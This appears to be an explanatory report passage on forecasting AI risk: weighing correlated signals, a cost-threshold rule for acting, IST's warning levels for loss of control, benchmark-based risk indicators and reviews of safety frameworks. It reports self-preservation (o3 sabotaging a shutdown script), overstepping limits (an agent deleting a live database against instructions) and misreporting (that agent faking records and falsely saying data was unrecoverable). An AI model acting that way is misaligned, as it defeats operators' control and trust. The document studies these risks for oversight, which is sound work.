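Most of the apparent agreement came from the releases. Such estimates are very rough with only a couple of years of data, so it is often more useful to know how each series is made. For example, two articles about token use may both rely on OpenRouter data.

Events that should directly affect only one series can also help show whether another series depends on it. OpenAI's summer discount raised the use of two models for reasons unrelated to danger. If incidents involving those models had risen in the same weeks, that would suggest that incident counts follow usage.

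By early 2026, H100 rents, Anthropic's revenue and the share of its job openings that were in sales had all risen sharply. Three independent signals of the strength above would raise a 2% probability to 72%. But the popularity of coding agents could explain much of all three increases, in which case the probability should be closer to 9%.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that the feared change is real, *C* the cost of a response, and *L* the loss that the response would avoid if the change is real. Acting costs *C* in every case and avoids an average loss of *p* · *L*. It is worthwhile when *p* · *L* is greater than *C*, or:

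*p* > *C* / *L*

*L* includes only the loss that this particular response would avoid. If a pause would prevent a tenth of a $50 billion harm, *L* is $5 billion. With invented but plausible figures, the rule gives very different thresholds for a cheap response and an expensive one:

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided | Act above | Acceptable false alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an evaluation early | $1 million | $20 million | 5% | Up to 19 |
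| Pause a model's release | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | Up to 4 |

With one signal, the probability is 9%, which is high enough to justify the evaluation but not the pause. A second, independent signal raises it to 34%, enough to justify both. If there is a 20% chance that the second signal was copied from the first, the probability is 18%, slightly too low to justify a pause.

The evaluation also helps to decide whether to pause. Suppose a bad result is ten times more likely if the change is real. That result would raise the probability of a real change from 9% to about 50%, well above the threshold for a pause. A reassuring result that is five times more likely if nothing has changed would lower the probability to 2%. The alarm that triggers the evaluation can be noisy because a false alarm costs $1 million and the evaluation will usually show that it was false.

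The rule depends on accurate estimates of *C* and *L*, and people disagree about both. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from too little preparation is vivid, while the harm from too much is diffuse and easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favor large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Too large an estimate of *L* can make the rule call for a pause whatever the indicators show. If a $1 billion pause would avoid a $10 trillion loss, the threshold is 0.01%, which the 2% starting probability already exceeds.

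Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and has saturated tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues do call for concrete triggers for *reassessment*, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself.

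These positions are compatible if the trigger starts a review. Minor responses can reasonably be automatic, because a mistake does little harm. For a major response, the trigger should probably require named people to decide by a fixed date. Otherwise they can keep putting off the decision while they wait for one more signal.

### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has designed a warning system for loss of control, meaning that an AI system's operators can no longer prevent or reverse what it does. It drew on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. The system has seven indicators:

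- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight
- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs in people
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- *Unauthorized resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the operator allows
- *Goal misgeneralization*: competently pursuing an unintended objective that gave good results in training
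- *Model and behavior drift*: gradually becoming less reliable or safe after deployment

Evidence that these behaviors are occurring determines the warning level:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about one indicator |
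| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

The lower levels can give advance warning because a behavior may appear in a laboratory before it appears in ordinary use. In one experiment IST cites, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. The upper levels mostly record what has already happened, like the phases Abraham and colleagues assigned to incident counts. IST acknowledges that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.

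It can also be hard to tell which level applies. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data could not be restored. IST calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But it also finds three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), concealment and real damage. Together, these findings meet three of the four conditions in the first part of level 4, and the table doesn't make clear whether all four must hold. IST takes no position on the current level.

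Counting indicators, like counting correlated signals, can count the same evidence more than once. For example, the definition of self-preservation includes concealing errors, but concealing an error also tends to create false beliefs and may be part of a covert plan, so one act of concealment can count as three indicators.

The levels also ignore how much AI is used. If use grows tenfold and the number of incidents per use stays the same, isolated incidents will become widespread and the level will rise. The table has no time window either, so it is unclear how a level could fall.

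The table doesn't assign actions to its levels, so it doesn't show what a developer or regulator should do differently at level 3 than at level 2. IST wants organizations to agree on responses before AI reaches critical thresholds, and it promised mitigation strategies in later publications. Anyone using the rule for acting would also need a probability of serious harm at each level, which the table doesn't include.

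### Key risk indicators

A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as indicators because benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model. They think tests with human participants and expert attempts to provoke harmful behavior are more comprehensive, but these are expensive and quickly go out of date. A benchmark qualifies if the best models score well below its maximum, researchers widely accept it, and its tasks resemble a step in causing the harm.

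The method then converts scores into estimates of damage. Experts assume that a benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed at something like writing a certain kind of malicious software. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and make similar estimates for the other factors in the risk, such as the number of attackers. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

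Such a risk model can give a warning before anyone has used the AI system in an attack, because it links a score to an amount of damage. Its output can also be used directly in the rule for acting. If a new AI model would raise expected damage by $300 million a year, and a safeguard costing $100 million would prevent half of that, the safeguard is worth buying. But the risk model's output doesn't determine whether the safeguard is required, so a developer or regulator still has to set a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

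Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They considered about two dozen benchmarks but used only Cybench and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real software flaws. The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

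That result is fragile. Nine human experts each had to make 50 estimates, and these covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small companies. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, human estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. In the two scenarios where risk appeared to fall, the simulated experts had often given narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

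All nine scenarios also rely on the same two benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence. If Cybench scores overstate real hacking skill, many of the estimates will be too high at once. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet phishing showed the largest increase at 2025 capabilities. Because Cybench is close to saturated, the method can probably no longer distinguish the newest models.

A dependence within each model may have the opposite effect. More people will attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, and the method doesn't account for this. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attackers who each have a 10% chance of success and one with 300 who each have a 30% chance. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 40 successful attacks, but the true average is 50.

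### What developers' safety frameworks monitor

Frontier developers' safety frameworks come closest to tying an indicator to an action. In an ideal framework, each risk indicator has a matching *control indicator*. For instance, if a model's hacking score passes a set level, the company must stop unless attempts to bypass the model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and none scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse. The clearest risk threshold was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI, which is met if, for several months, advances as large as the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth of the time they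 took in 2024. Only four companies scored at least 50% for a commitment to stop if safeguards fall short.

The frameworks were especially weak on monitoring anything besides capability. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as what attackers can do or how much it costs them to get dangerous help from a model. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it considers information from sources other than model tests, and Meta scored 25% for recognizing that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring for new kinds of risk after release.

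These scores describe published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria are deliberately demanding and come from a framework that the reviewers' own organization, SaferAI, helped develop. The review also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

Still, the gap matters because capability is only one part of the risk. If a price cut triples the number of people who can afford to attack with a model, expected damage could triple without any change in the model's test scores. A framework that tracks only capability would raise no alarm, but the price of a fixed level of capability would have fallen before the damage rose, and anyone can track that price from public data.
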